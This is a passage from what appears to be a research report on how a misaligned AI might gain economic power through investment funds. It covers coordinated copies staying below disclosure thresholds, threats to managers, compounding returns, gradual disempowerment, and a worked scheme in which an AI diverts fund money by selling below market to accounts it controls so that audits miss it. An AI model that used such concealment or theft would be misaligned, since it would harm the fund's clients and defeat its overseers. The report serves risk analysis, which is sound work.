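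Copies of one AI could get around the threshold. Ten funds with 4.9% each would own 49% of a company, and at 80% turnout they would have outright control, with 61% of the votes. In a company worth $2 billion, these stakes would cost $980 million. US law adds together the holdings of investors who act as a group, but it was written for people, who coordinate by agreeing on a plan. It is unclear whether ten copies that each reached the same vote without communicating would count as a group. Their holdings would still be public, because managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must publish their holdings every quarter.

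Derivatives can hide more of an investor's exposure. In 2021 the family investment firm Archegos collapsed after using swaps, contracts that pay the return on a share without ownership of it, to build huge exposures to a handful of companies. Its name did not appear in the public filings, and its banks lost more than $10 billion. But swaps carry no votes, so they gave Archegos no direct say in the companies.

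### Threats

Managers sometimes give way to an investor who only threatens to sell. Broccardo and colleagues cite a model by Admati and Pfleiderer in which a large shareholder with private information can use this threat to press managers to raise the company's value.

| Threat | What managers could lose | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the shares | 2.8% to 6.3% of the value of their own shares, at the largest scale in Cheng and colleagues' main case | It takes trillions of dollars, and the seller also loses as the price falls |
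| Refuse new finance | The next funding round, for a young company | Other investors will fund a good project |
| Vote against directors | Their seats | It takes a majority |
| Call in a loan | Much of their freedom, in a bad year | The borrower has to breach a covenant first |

A chief executive with $50 million of her company's shares would lose about $3.2 million if the share price fell 6.3%. She may care more about that loss than about the company's cost of capital.

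Cheng and colleagues find that when investors announce that they will divest from a company in ten years, about 70% of the fall in its share price happens immediately. An openly published threat to divest could therefore put pressure on a company long before any fund sold a share.

A threat is harder to keep secret, because somebody at the company has to receive it. The message would leave a record, and the manager who read it could ask the fund's staff about it. SEC staff also said in February 2025 that investors may lose the right to use the shorter disclosure form if they make their support for directors conditional on a company adopting their proposals. An AI that made threats would therefore be much easier to notice than one that only voted.

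### Would anybody take the money away?

Clients leave funds mostly because of poor returns. Renaissance's largest outside fund shrank by almost half in under six years, while Two Sigma's assets have reached a record since the SEC's findings about its models. Clients would have little reason to leave an AI that earned good returns, even if it voted the fund's shares for its own ends. Hedge funds also commonly limit withdrawals to once a quarter and require a month or more of notice.

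Rivals respond quickly when an AI pays too much for shares. If it props up a favoured company by buying $1 billion of shares at 10% above their value, other traders will sell to it, and the fund will lose about $91 million when the price returns to that value. Rivals have no such incentive to respond when an AI votes its shares badly, because they cannot profit from its votes. Regulators are slow to act. For example, the SEC's order against Two Sigma came almost six years after the firm's staff noticed the weakness in its controls.

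Another restraint, which Pinter calls price discipline, may work even if no one notices the misalignment. In Pinter's model, each firm's AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and raising its proxy score. When all the agents divert more capacity to their scores, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. Because the agents also value profit, this draws them back to useful work.

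The discipline weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, for example because one agent disrupts software they all share. The loss cuts profits but leaves the agents' scores untouched. As it becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to an agent compared with its score. An agent that diverts some of its capacity settles where

share of profit it expects firms to keep × return on useful work = return on the proxy score

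In one of Pinter's numerical examples, this condition holds at three different levels of diversion. The figures below follow from his parameters:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Return on one more unit of useful work, before the loss | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| The same return, allowing for the expected loss | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

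Scarcity disciplines agents by making useful work five times as profitable in the high outcome as in the low one, but the expected loss more than cancels this gain. Identical firms with identical agents can end up at either outcome, depending on what the agents expect the others to do. The middle outcome is fragile because a small error in those expectations moves firms away from it.

Discipline can also fail altogether. In this example, if the agents' weight on their scores rose by about 18%, the low outcome would disappear and only the high one would remain. Putting many firms' agents under one controller could reduce or increase diversion. A large controller would take into account that a common loss hits all its clients, which encourages useful work, but also that useful work raises the wages its clients pay, which discourages it.

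Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to score well without doing the work. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. Spending more on verification does not always do so, because the additional useful work raises wages and makes such work less profitable.

To gauge how serious the problem is, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values and collected 12 sets of answers. These implied that agents would divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss and no second, worse outcome. This is weak evidence, because nobody has fitted Pinter's model to data and AI models are a questionable source on their own misalignment. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied also put the chance of a common loss much higher, at about 68% and 83%.

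The mechanism could apply to investing. If many AI-run funds neglected their research, share prices would become less accurate and careful research would become more profitable. A wave of forced selling, as in August 2007, could be the common loss. But nobody in Pinter's model withdraws capital, and he leaves firms switching to a rival AI provider to future work. The model therefore shows that prices alone can partly restrain a misaligned AI, but not whether clients would also restrain it by withdrawing their money.

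### Five billion dollars at 30% a year

An AI might not need clients to hand over trillions if it could grow a smaller sum. Suppose it starts with $5 billion, about what Bridgewater's AIA fund has, and earns 30% a year without withdrawals:

$5 billion × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ $68.9 billion

After ten years of very high returns, the fund would be worth less than 0.07% of the world's listed shares. With hedge funds' average borrowing, it could hold about $160 billion of assets, or 0.16%. If share markets grew by 7% a year from $100 trillion, the fund's own money would take about 27 years to reach 1% of their value.

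Growth would probably stop long before that. In its tenth year the fund would have to make $15.9 billion, much of it from other traders, who would learn from their losses. Large orders also move prices against the buyer. Renaissance's Medallion fund has some of the best returns on record, but the firm pays out the profits and keeps the fund at a size usually estimated at around $10 billion.

Using the money for influence would slow growth further. If the AI gave up five percentage points of return a year to support companies it favoured, it would have $46.6 billion after ten years instead of $68.9 billion.

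Although $68.9 billion is small compared with world markets, it would buy five companies worth $10 billion each outright at a takeover premium of 30%. That might be enough for an AI that needed control of only a few firms, such as a chipmaker and a data-centre operator. But such purchases are public, require people to sign contracts, and often need approval from competition authorities.

### An AI that keeps its own profits

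In the growth case, the money belongs to the fund's clients. If a $5 billion fund earns 30% and charges a fifth of its profits, the clients gain $1.2 billion and the manager $300 million. The AI owns nothing, because it is not a legal person. To keep money of its own, the AI would need a cryptocurrency wallet, a person acting as a front, or a company whose owner did what the AI asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

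If an AI diverted 0.1% of the $5 billion each year, or $5 million, and earned 30% a year on it, it would have $213 million after ten years. The fund's returns would not expose the theft. If the yearly gap between the fund's return and its benchmark's has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a shortfall of 0.1 points a year would take 6,400 years to reach two standard errors.

Ordinary bookkeeping would expose a direct transfer much more easily. A custodian, usually a bank, holds a fund's securities and cash, and comparing its records with the fund's would reveal the transfer within days. The AI would have to lose the money in trades instead, by selling slightly below the market price to an account it controlled. A fund that turned over its portfolio eight times a year would buy and sell $80 billion of shares, and a $5 million loss would be less than 0.01% of that. But a seller on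 a stock exchange usually cannot choose the buyer, so the AI would need private deals or thinly traded assets, where each trade is easier to question.

If an AI succeeded, its clients could no longer withdraw the money, because it would no longer be theirs. With $213 million, the AI could fund dozens of start-ups or hire people, but it could not influence a large listed company.

### Disempowerment without a plan

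All of this assumes an AI with a hidden aim, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy even if every AI did what its owner asked. They say markets serve people fairly well today partly because people do the work and spend the income. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI did most of the work and made most of the decisions, companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

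Competition could shift control of capital to software. Suppose two managers start with the same amount of money. One reviews every decision and returns 6% a year, while the other lets software decide and returns 6.5%. After 20 years, the careful manager still has 48% of the combined money, so the difference in returns has little effect by itself. If 5% of the careful manager's money also moves to the rival each year, its share falls to 17%. Software then runs most of the capital, although no one decided that it should and each client who moved had a sensible reason.

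Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or grow wealthier but lose their say over where resources go. An example would be a saver whose pension keeps rising while software picks the companies, votes the shares and chooses the managers who run the software. In absolute disempowerment, which depends on far more than investment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other basic resources because AI systems outbid them.

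*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which helps to tell when delegation goes too far. It notes that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also exists at several levels. A saver who cannot choose individual shares still controls her retirement savings if she can set a target, see whether the fund is on course and move her money when it is not. An investment committee that approves every software recommendation unread has lost control of the choice of managers, even if the software has no goals of its own.

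Competitive pressure is weak so far. European funds that use AI have not clearly beaten others and have mostly had net withdrawals, so clients are not yet pressing careful managers to move to level 3. Workload is a stronger pressure, because staff with other duties cannot read every voting proposal carefully. This pushes firms to delegate whether or not software votes better.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without an AI secretly pursuing its own ends, so better detection of scheming would not prevent it. But it is easier to reverse early on, because each step is visible and legal, and owners keep the right to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners who took decisions back would fall behind those who did not, and that companies made rich by AI would lobby against any law requiring everyone to do so. That is plausible once AI does most of the work, but investment firms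 are not close to that point.

### The sceptics' case and the weakest premise

There is good reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would choose investment first, since an AI clever enough to manage billions in secret would probably have quicker ways to gain power than buying shares. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need shares. Investment is still worth considering as a route to power because people are voluntarily handing over investment decisions, and an AI that already votes a fund's shares can influence firms without breaking into anything.

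People own the capital and can switch off the software in every system described in this report, which limits how long an AI could act against its owners once they knew. That control offers little protection against small, repeated choices that nobody examines, such as votes that cost each client a few dollars.

The evidence on divestment supports the sceptics most clearly. Even large groups of investors barely affect companies by selling shares, so an AI could do little to punish firms by trading their shares. This evidence does not apply to votes, loans or new finance, and Berk and van Binsbergen themselves consider votes and new finance more effective than divestment.

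The weakest premise today is that AI systems direct much capital at levels 3 and 4. AI-led funds and accounts hold $5.5 billion, about 0.005% of the value of the world's listed shares, and most of it is in trading, which gives little influence. The larger sums at level 3 are managed by rules too simple to have aims. However, AI systems could come to direct many shareholder votes within months. JPMorgan's asset management arm gave itself less than three months to switch to Proxy IQ. Moving that tool from level 2 to level 3 would require no new capital, only a decision to stop waiting for portfolio managers' approval.
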